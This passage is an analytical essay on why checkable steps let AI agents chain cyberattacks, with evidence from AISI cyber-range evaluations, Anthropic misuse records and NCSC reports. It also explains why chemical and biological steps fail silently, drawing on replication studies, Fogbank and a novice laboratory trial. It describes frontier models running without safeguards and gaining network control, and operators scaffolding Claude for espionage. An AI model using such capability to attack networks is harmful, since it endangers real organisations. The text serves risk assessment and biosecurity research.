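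Confirming that a hole exists is much easier, since one input that gets through is enough. This favours attackers, who need only one attempt to succeed, over defenders, who need every attempt to fail. However, attackers usually don't have a copy of the target's network or of the tools its defenders use to watch it, so a program that passes every test on the attacker's own computer may still fail, or set off an alarm, on the real target.

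## How well AI systems now chain the steps of a cyberattack

To measure how well AI systems carry out whole attacks, researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks safely. The UK's AISI has built a series of them to see how far AI agents get without human help. In April 2026, the best model solved AISI's first range in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models were solving a much better protected range in every completed run.

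### Feedback from the network

An attack on a network is a chain in which each step provides something the next one needs, such as a password or access to another machine. The agent can check its progress at almost every step, because the network's response usually shows whether a command worked or a password opened an account. After a failure, the agent still has what it gained earlier, as Hora keeps his finished assemblies, and can try something else. Researchers can also reset the range and run the whole attack again.

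The agent doesn't need a grader to tell it whether each step worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, the testers told agents only whether they had completed the whole task. The agents got all their other feedback from the simulated network, as an intruder would from a real one.

A failed command usually produces an error, but an agent that never examines a particular machine gets no message about what it missed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on a separate set of ranges, lists overlooked openings among the systems' main weaknesses.

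### The first two ranges

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run machinery. Both networks are weakly protected, the agent starts with access to them, and nobody defends them.

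AISI published the April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and it averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

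Under the formula pⁿ, a small improvement per step can produce such a change. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that finished 3 attempts in 10 would get past each step 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 6 in 10 would do so 98.4% of the time. These rates include retries, since an agent can attempt a step repeatedly until its computing budget runs out.

But the steps don't seem equally hard. If the model had a 96.3% chance of completing each step, the seven failed attempts in April would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. They reached about 18, so the model probably got through the early steps fairly easily and got stuck on a few hard ones later. AISI saw a similar pattern with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from results like these whether a model lacks the skill for one particular step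 or the ability to keep a long plan going.

### A protected network with no planted route

The designers of the first two ranges arranged weaknesses in a sequence for the agent to find. Zero Energy, the hardened range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has no planted route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its protections include security software on the machines and a separate workstation for administrators. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's agency for defending computer networks, helped review the design. The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

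AISI tested three OpenAI models. The times and costs below come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successful runs are too few to show that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, because a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time.

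The security company Irregular had found a much smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on individual tasks. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older model averaged 94% on tasks that simulate parts of a network attack, and the newer one averaged 100%. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, but a model with a 94% chance of completing each step, and no retries, would complete only 14% of 32-step attacks.

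The models had no prepared steps to follow on Zero Energy, so they had to devise their own checks. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This approach is practical only where experiments produce results quickly, as they usually do in software.

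The conditions of the test were favourable in several ways:

- The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a user of the public versions could do.
- Security software ran automatically on the machines, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms.
- A mistake in the setup of a router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which the designers had meant them to do.
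- AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protection because it didn't work well inside the simulation.

The head start makes it hard to know how the models would have done starting from outside the network. AISI also points out that Zero Energy is small and has no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. That could make it easier than a real target, or harder, since old systems and careless users often give an intruder a way in. A larger budget, better supporting software or help from a person might have improved the results.

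Each model received the whole goal openly, so the runs show how well a single model can do the joining and checking when nothing makes it refuse, not how well a decomposition attack would work. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Why a larger budget brings more success

AISI measures computing budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far.

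A simple model of repeated attempts produces this pattern. Suppose an agent overcomes some obstacles once in ten tries, some once in a hundred and some once in a thousand. With ten tries per obstacle, it will get past most of the first group, and with a hundred it will get past nearly all of the first and most of the second. If the groups are equally large, each tenfold increase in tries adds about the same number of successes. This works only if the agent can recognise which try succeeded.

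The tests by McFadyen and colleagues broadly support this explanation. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, where a model can't test its answer, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points out of 100. On hard academic questions, letting a model submit further answers added 25 percentage points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't. Some of the gain with feedback probably came from guessing until an answer was right, and the researchers didn't make this comparison for the hacking tasks.

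Even with a good check, more tries help only while the agent still has something new to try. On a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 percentage points, and more than 90% of the unsolved runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Even on The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off short of the full 32 steps on average, before it had used its whole budget.

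Starting again is also less useful than continuing when a run accumulates work, because the new run has to repeat the earlier steps. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten separate runs and counted a success if any of them worked. This added 19 points on the academic questions, but only 3 to 6 on three sets of computer tasks. For the newest models, ten short runs sometimes did worse than one long one.

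Across 289 programming and hacking tasks, AISI found that the longer a task would take a human expert, the more tokens even the most efficient model needed. But better models can complete longer tasks within the same token limit. In February 2026, AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, and AISI no longer had tasks long enough to measure them properly.

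### What attackers do with AI

Records of real misuse show less chaining than tests on cyber ranges do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the account holders used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 69% used it to help build tools. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network after breaking in, so most of these attackers got help with parts of an attack but had to connect them themselves.

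Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of different techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation (0.27). The 54 accounts used to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

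Guru and colleagues conclude that the riskiest attackers stand out by how they chain the steps of an attack. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It received a risk score of 100, even though several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. Its operators had built software around Claude, known as scaffolding, that in effect automated recombination by letting the model run tools, read the results and choose the next step.

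The conclusion depends heavily on that one campaign. Among the other accounts, higher risk was associated with hands-on work inside a network, which isn't the same as chaining many steps automatically. The risk score also counts Claude's contribution, so attackers who give Claude more of the work will tend to score higher by definition. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

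Later cases include more automation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage group whose AI agents tested its tools and rebuilt them automatically, though people still selected the targets. Anthropic chose the cases in the report because they were notable.

### Live targets and alarms

On a range, a failed attempt takes a little time and money. On a live network it can also alert the defenders. Suppose each try has a chance s of success and a chance d of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, and that otherwise the attacker can try again. If P is the chance of eventual success, then P = s + (1 − s − d)P, which gives:

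chance of success before an alarm = s / (s + d)

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try and nobody watching will get in eventually, after 20 tries on average. If each try also has a 5% chance of ending the attack, the attacker's overall chance of getting in is 50%. If each try has a 20% chance of ending the attack, the overall chance falls to 20%. Defenders who respond to alarms therefore remove much of the advantage of being able to retry easily. AISI's ranges had no such defenders.

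In March 2026 the NCSC described AI agents' attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In June, *AgentCyberRange* reported that agents left warning signs when they faced defences, struggled with long chains and varied greatly from run to run. Both assessments are older than the models that solved Zero Energy, but Irregular found almost no recent progress in avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that involve this skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could still pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

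An attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit can accept a low success rate and move on after each alarm. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described on November 24, 2026 fit this pattern. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in them since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining hacking software made for security testers with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. This made them faster and more persistent at lower cost, but the NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

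That finding counts against the idea that AI has given ordinary attackers new kinds of attack. It is consistent with software fragments being easy to join and check, which would first make familiar attacks easier to repeat. Defenders can also test software easily. Martin's earlier article, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand security flaws in a month.

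The NCSC's November assessment covers past attacks, mostly carried out with widely available tools. A week later, the NCSC responded to the advance in what the strongest models could do in a post with a much less reassuring title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

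## Why chemical and biological steps fail without showing it

Much of what determines whether a chemical or biological step has succeeded is invisible, so people who work with these materials need a separate test to find out what they have. Dried yeast, for example, looks the same whether it is alive or dead. An intruder who guesses a password, by contrast, knows at once that it worked because the account opens.

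A baker can easily check whether yeast is alive by putting some in warm, sugared water, where live yeast foams within about ten minutes. The test uses only a spoonful of the packet.

Live and dead beans look alike, so a seed merchant usually tests a batch by letting some of them sprout. This takes a week or more, and nobody will buy the sprouted beans. Even ten sprouts out of ten don't prove that the whole batch is good, because a batch in which only 74% of the beans are alive would give that result about 5% of the time.

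If only four of the ten sprout, the merchant doesn't know why. The beans may be old, or the soil may have been too cold. Scientists separate such explanations with a control, a second test run alongside the first on material whose condition they already know. If good beans also fail in the same soil, the soil is the problem. But this works only for someone who already has good beans, and a person making something for the first time often has no known sample to compare against.

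When most steps go right, an unreliable test can reject more good results than bad ones. Suppose 80% of a person's steps go right, and a test passes 80% of the good results and 30% of the faulty ones. Then 53% of the results that fail the test are good.

People's hopes affect how they read a doubtful result. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) describes a study by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in which one group of experimenters believed their rats were good at mazes and another believed theirs were bad. The rats were assigned at random, but the supposedly bright ones did better. Bergman and Danheiser, both chemists, think the same bias exists in the "harder" sciences. This bias makes someone who badly wants a step to have worked more likely to pass one that failed.

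### What written procedures leave out

A recipe that says to leave dough at room temperature works in the author's kitchen, which may have been warm without the author noticing. *Organic Syntheses*, a journal that publishes only procedures its editors have tested, doesn't accept "room temperature" as an instruction. In the journal's *Instructions for Authors*, Danheiser (2025) tells chemists to give the temperature in degrees, describe how they fitted every opening of the flask, and supply photographs of the apparatus. He also expects them to name the supplier of each chemical, particularly where trace impurities may differ between suppliers.

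According to Chemistry World's *It pays to know when taking shortcuts is acceptable*, chemists who can't match a published result are more often missing a detail of the method than dealing with fraud or a misidentified product. The stirring rate, the humidity, the empty space above the liquid or an unnoticed contaminant can change the outcome. Such cases are rare, so chemists can usually ignore details like humidity. But a written procedure doesn't mark the exceptions, because its author didn't know about them either.

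*Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines, Su and colleagues, 2014) describes two experienced laboratories, one in Boston and one in Berkeley, that used what they thought was the same method to separate cells from breast tissue but got different results. Comparing their written protocols didn't reveal why. They found the cause only when researchers from both laboratories did the work side by side and saw that one team stirred the tissue vigorously while the other rocked it gently.

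Even a complete procedure assumes that the reader has the same materials as the author, and living materials change as they grow. In *Genetic and Transcriptional Evolution Alters Cancer Cell Line Drug Response*, Ben-David, Siranosian and colleagues (2018) compared 27 strains of a widely used breast cancer cell line, all with the same name and origin. They tested 321 anti-cancer compounds on the strains, and at least 75% of the compounds that strongly inhibited some strains had no effect on others.

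An AI system that has learned from published procedures can therefore reproduce one accurately and still omit something essential. It may also repeat exaggerated results. Bergman and Danheiser mention chemists who report only the best yield (the amount of product as a share of the theoretical maximum) they ever got from a reaction. They also cite the editors of another journal, *Organic Letters*, who found signs that someone had manually removed unwanted peaks from the test data in 2–3% of submitted manuscripts. A reader who follows a procedure with exaggerated results and gets an ordinary one may look for a mistake that isn't there.

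### Delay, loss and scale

Many biological tests are slow because cells need days to grow and an animal may need weeks to develop a condition. People usually keep working while they wait. Someone who makes one batch a week and waits 12 weeks for the first result will have made about a dozen batches with the same fault before learning of it.

A failed step often destroys everything made so far, as happens to Simon's watchmaker Tempus, but successful steps lose material too. If each of ten steps keeps 80% of what goes into it, only 10.7% is left at the end, so a person who wants one full portion has to start with more than nine. Every test sample comes out of this shrinking stock, and so does any reserve kept in case a later step fails. Biologists have an advantage over chemists because they can freeze some living cells and grow more from them later, although the new cells may not behave exactly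 like the old ones.

A process that works with a small amount may fail with a large one. A cup of soup cools in minutes, but a stockpot stays hot for hours. If a container becomes ten times as wide, deep and tall, its volume grows a thousandfold but its surface only a hundredfold, so each unit of surface has to release the heat from ten times as much liquid. A large pot also takes longer to stir evenly. A cook who multiplies every ingredient by a thousand and otherwise follows the recipe exactly therefore doesn't reproduce the conditions of the small batch.

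*Organic Syntheses* takes this into account when its editors test a procedure. At least one run must use exactly the author's scale, and the others must use no less than half of it.

### What chemists can check

Chemists have a great advantage over the seed merchant because a pure substance has fixed properties. A trained chemist can measure how its molecules absorb light or respond to a magnetic field, then compare the results with those expected from the right molecule. *Organic Syntheses* requires this evidence and proof that the product is at least 97% pure. Danheiser insists that authors test the same material they counted in the yield, not a specially cleaned sample. If an author uses a product in the next step without purifying it, the journal requires test results for both the crude product and a purified sample.

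These tests let a chemist check the work between steps. They also make the parts of a chemical project easier to combine than the ingredients of a loaf, because sufficiently pure samples of the same substance behave alike, no matter who made them or how. A chemist with the right instruments and training can often find the step that failed and repeat only that one. Someone without them can't tell what their clear liquid or white powder is.

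Chemical procedures can be hard to repeat even with good tests, and the journal *Organic Syntheses* has measured how often experts fail. Before it publishes a procedure, a member of its editorial board has the procedure repeated in their own laboratory, where the checkers must complete at least two successful runs of each step. Their yield should generally be no more than about 5% below the author's. According to Bergman and Danheiser, the journal rejected 7.5% of articles submitted between 2010 and 2016 because the checkers could not come reasonably close to the reported yield or selectivity (how far a reaction favours the wanted product over others). Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) cites an earlier editorial by Danheiser, which put the rate at about 12% for 1982 to 2005 and 3–5% more recently.

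The checkers had the advantage of unusually detailed instructions from chemists who knew that somebody would repeat their work and who gave advice when a problem came up. Depth-First argues that the failure rate is worse than it looks, given the pool of work from which the journal draws. But a rejection usually means that the yield was lower than reported, and Bergman and Danheiser say that complete failure to repeat a result is rare in chemistry, so somebody who would settle for a poor yield would fail less often than 1 time in 13.

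AIchemy's *The Reproducibility Crisis in Chemistry* notes that in a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature*, more than 70% of respondents had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's results, with chemists reporting the highest rate. But the survey counted anyone who had ever failed, so its result is compatible with a failure rate of only 7.5%. At that rate, a chemist who tries 20 published procedures has a 79% chance of at least one failure.

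If a project required ten procedures in a row, each with an independent 7.5% chance of being irreproducible, all ten would work only 46% of the time. Repeating the ones that failed wouldn't help much, because the checkers at *Organic Syntheses* had already tried such procedures more than once and asked the authors for help.

### Standard parts in a living cell

Biologists can sequence a piece of DNA quickly and accurately to check whether it is the one they wanted. Finding out what it will do inside a cell is much harder, as synthetic biologists learned when they tried to build with standard parts.

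Tom Knight, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed the BioBrick standard in 2003. BioBricks are pieces of DNA with matching ends, so anyone can join any two by the same method. The joined piece has the same standard ends and can be used as part of something larger. Students in iGEM, an annual competition, have since added thousands of BioBricks to a shared collection.

The standard made the DNA easy to join, but the parts did not always behave the same way once joined. In Davis's terms, one part could use the other's output, but the two might still depend on conflicting assumptions about the rest of the system. Kosuri, Goodman and colleagues (2013) measured this effect in *Composability of Regulatory Sequences Controlling Transcription and Translation in Escherichia coli*. In a common laboratory bacterium, they combined parts that control how often the cell copies a gene with parts that control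 how much protein it makes from each copy. They built 12,563 combinations and used a simple model to predict the output of each from the typical strength of its two parts.

Protein levels were within a factor of two of the prediction 64% of the time. The worst 5% of combinations were off by a factor of 13 on average. If a design had five genes, and each independently had a 64% chance of producing protein within a factor of two of the prediction, all five would do so only 11% of the time.

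Better standards can help. In *Precise and Reliable Gene Expression via Standard Transcription and Translation Initiation Elements*, Mutalik, Guimaraes and colleagues (2013) redesigned the junction between the two kinds of part so that one would interfere less with the other. Their combinations came within a factor of two of the target about 93% of the time, which would raise the figure for five genes from 11% to 70%. Kosuri and colleagues instead suggested that biologists could search for the right combination without having to predict it, since thousands can be built and measured at once.

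This uses checkability to make up for poor composability, as a programmer does by changing code until it runs. It was practical because the bacteria produced a glowing protein, and a machine can quickly measure the glow of many cells. Few properties are so easy to measure, and nobody can test 12,563 combinations if each test takes weeks.

One difficulty is that all the parts in a cell draw on the same supplies of energy and raw material, so a new gene can slow down an old one even if the designer never connected them. With ten such parts, the number of possible clashes is closer to 45, where any two parts can clash, than to nine, where only neighbours in a line can. *Five Hard Truths for Synthetic Biology* (Kwok, 2010) reports that it took roughly 150 person-years to engineer microbes to make the precursor of a malaria drug, including finding the genes and refining the parts that control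 them. The team that built Aesop complained that their software took nearly five person-years.

Cells can also lose an added part through mutation. Those that do tend to multiply faster, because the part usually uses some of a cell's energy. Suppose one cell in a million has lost the part and divides 10% more often than the rest. After the other cells have divided about 200 times, half of the culture will lack the part. The flask looks the same throughout, and a test on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

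### Cancer experiments that nobody could repeat as written

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology indicates how much these problems add up in practice. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains what stopped the rest.

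Many of the obstacles arose before any lab work began. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the team to plan a repeat, so the team wrote to the original authors. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or didn't reply. The team also needed the original data to work out how large each repeat should be. These data were public for only four experiments, and for 68% the team couldn't get them even by asking.

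Then the experiments did not go as planned. Although outside experts had reviewed the protocols, 67% needed changes after work began, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. In one study of skin cancer, the mice in the comparison group developed tumours within about a week, much sooner than in the original experiment. As a result, the researchers finished the experiment without being able to tell whether cells with a certain mutation form tumours faster.

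The missing detail is more relevant here than the figure of 50 out of 193, because it would hold up anyone who had only the paper to go on. That figure is not the success rate for following a biological recipe, since the project was testing claims, some of which may have been wrong. In the experiments the team completed, the effects were typically 85% smaller than in the original papers. The team also had to keep to plans it had published in advance, whereas someone who only wants a method to work can keep adjusting it.

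### Fogbank

In 2000 the US government began to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines, and needed more of a classified material code-named Fogbank, which American plants had made in the 1980s. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had few records of the process. Almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and the only old facility left was a small pilot plant.

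NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning. The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003 and got some back in 2004. NNSA dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of successful nuclear tests, and partly because the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

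In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort didn't fix them in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for the substitute NNSA had earlier abandoned, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they had nothing to assemble.

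An article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal later explained the technical cause, as summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The new process produced a purer material, but the material needed one of the old impurities to work as intended, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back. Nobody recorded this in the 1980s because nobody knew the impurity mattered. A chemist who tested the new batches only for purity would have rated them above the originals.

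NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency called the difficulties normal for a new production line, though it agreed that the retirements had made them worse. This denial is compatible with the Los Alamos explanation, because NNSA could have had all of the original workers' written instructions and still lacked one that the workers didn't know to include.

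It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the chemistry. GAO mostly blames management, and notes that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. NNSA also had to meet a very strict standard. The United States no longer explodes warheads to test them, so the agency had to show by other means that the new material would perform as well as the old. The standard was looser for the B61 bomb, which NNSA was refurbishing at the same time. NNSA failed to produce a new material for that weapon as well, but stayed on schedule, partly because a change in the objectives allowed it to use the original material.

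An attacker may also accept a product that no government would certify. But even with a pilot plant, the national weapons laboratories and old warheads to compare against, NNSA did not make Fogbank successfully until the spring of 2008, about a year after it discovered the bad batches.

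## Where novices went wrong in a laboratory trial with AI help

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI systems help novices do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. AI help made no measurable difference to how many people finished. Researchers who later read the participants' notebooks found that, in one important task, about half of the AI users who got as far as requesting materials had made a mistake on paper that manual skill could not fix. Before then, the trial's result had looked like evidence that novices lack the necessary manual skill.

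### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI systems and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt each task as often as they liked. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no procedures or human help. The laboratory's inventory included materials they didn't need.

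The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology requests. Participants therefore had little reason to split their questions, so the trial mainly shows what novices can do with the answers they get.

The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids, and the fifth involved measuring genetic material. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky people can change the result substantially.

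The organisers had expected many more people to succeed. They had assumed a success rate for each core task to decide how many participants they needed.

| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
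| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The organisers expected AI to help most with the DNA task, where participants can do an essential part of the work on a computer. It was the only core task in which the AI group did worse.

The AI group's largest advantage was in growing cells. If AI had no effect, chance would produce an advantage at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% limit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of AI users succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others. Chance would produce that difference 2.5% of the time. AI users also finished this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result near the limit is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only test.

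After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get more out of the data. The model estimates that AI made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing all three core tasks.

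### Further along, but not finished

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For every step except the last one of the DNA task, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached it.

This is weaker evidence than 21 separate wins would be, because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist at later steps. The result is better treated as four comparisons, one for each task. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks.

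In the DNA task, AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but did not request the right ones any sooner. According to Hong and colleagues, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong supplies.

The two tasks also differed in when participants could discover a mistake. In the cell task, they handed in cells for counting after each of three rounds, so they could check their work before going on. In the DNA task, they chose their pieces and did several stages of bench work before the product was first tested. That test was accurate and returned results within 24 hours, but a wrong choice went undetected until then. The DNA task had both later checks and worse advice, so the trial can't separate their effects.

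People had six weeks for the DNA task. Judging by the time-to-completion figures, those who succeeded finished about a month after it opened, on average. They were also working on other tasks during that time.

A real project would have been harder than the trial. Active Site kept the tasks separate for safety, and staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so someone who had failed to assemble DNA could still try to produce a virus. The organisers also provided the laboratory and all the materials. Nobody had to make one task's product work in the next, so the final figures don't measure recombination in the full sense.

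People who succeeded in the DNA task were also more likely to succeed in the virus task. Multiplying the average success rates for the two tasks predicts that about two people in each group would complete both, but four did in the AI group and five in the internet group.

### What the notebooks showed

Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the records of the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They concentrate on the choice of pieces, because participants could make that choice entirely on a computer and an AI system should have been able to help.

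In the original count, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to produce the correct DNA, which suggested that the other 44 had failed during the lab work.

However, the original count credited anyone who requested the right pieces, even if they also requested several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out what each person had put together in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a combination of pieces that could not work, and another four had the right pieces but joined them in an unsuitable way.

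| AI group, DNA task | Original count | Reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

As a check on the pieces people used, the original count passed 23 of the 27 faulty combinations, a false-pass rate of 85%.

The correction reverses the apparent importance of the two barriers, since bad advice did more harm than the trial had suggested and lack of manual skill did less. In the original count, four people failed on paper and 44 at the bench. In the reanalysis, 31 failed on paper and 17 at the bench. Both counts include 12 successes, so the final result alone could not have distinguished them.

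Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%, because they can't know how the 31 people with unworkable choices would have done with workable ones. Some would probably have made mistakes in the laboratory too. The 29 who chose correctly may also be more careful in general, and so better than average at the bench. If none of the other 31 could have succeeded, the rate for all 60 would be 20%.

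These counts alone don't explain why AI gave no advantage in the DNA task, because they cover only the AI group. The internet group did about equally well without advice from a model, and comparing the two would require knowing how many people in that group also used the wrong pieces. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the lenient count.

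Participants could repeat the task as often as they liked, yet 31 still made an unworkable choice on their last attempt. Repetition helps with a slip of the hand, which may not happen again, but not when someone follows the same wrong advice each time. A novice who gets a bad result may blame their own technique instead of the advice.

The researchers also missed the mistake for a long time. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper published in February 2026 still counted 56 correct choices. In a post that month, METR (2026), a research group that worked on the trial, asked how anyone could search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues published their answer in November 2026.

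SecureBio has a position in the wider dispute over manual skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warned biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience in the laboratory as a defence. That piece appeared nine days before the reanalysis, and Mak is an author of both. But the recount depends on what participants wrote in their notebooks, not on anyone's view of how hard laboratory work is.

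### How quickly the result has aged

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in the 2025 conversations. The older models also gave much less reliable advice when a question was badly written, which matters for novices because they often don't know what to ask.

Better advice might have raised the AI group's success rate. If 54 of the 60 people had made a workable choice, and 41% of these had succeeded at the bench, there would have been 22 successes instead of 12. That is 29% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the people who chose badly would have been as good at the bench as the others.

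Other findings about AI systems have also become outdated. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. The effects that disappeared were mostly failures of ability, such as errors in arithmetic or invented references. Recommending the wrong pieces of DNA is also a failure of ability, so newer models may make that mistake less often, but they don't change how steadily a novice handles a sample.

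Measuring how much novices gain from the newer models would require another trial, which METR recommends running about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

### Novices working only on a computer

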